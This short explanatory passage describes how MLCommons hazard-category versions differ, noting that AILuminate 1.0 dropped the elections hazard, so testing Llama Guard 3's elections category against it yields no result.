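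MLCommons, the industry group whose hazard categories appear in some chatbot filters, numbers the versions of its list. Version 0.5, from April 2024, had 13 hazards. AILuminate 1.0, released that December, had 12, because it no longer included elections. Llama Guard 3, a filter released between the two, has a category for elections. A developer who tests it on AILuminate 1.0 gets no result for that category, and would need to compare the filter's categories with AILuminate's to notice.
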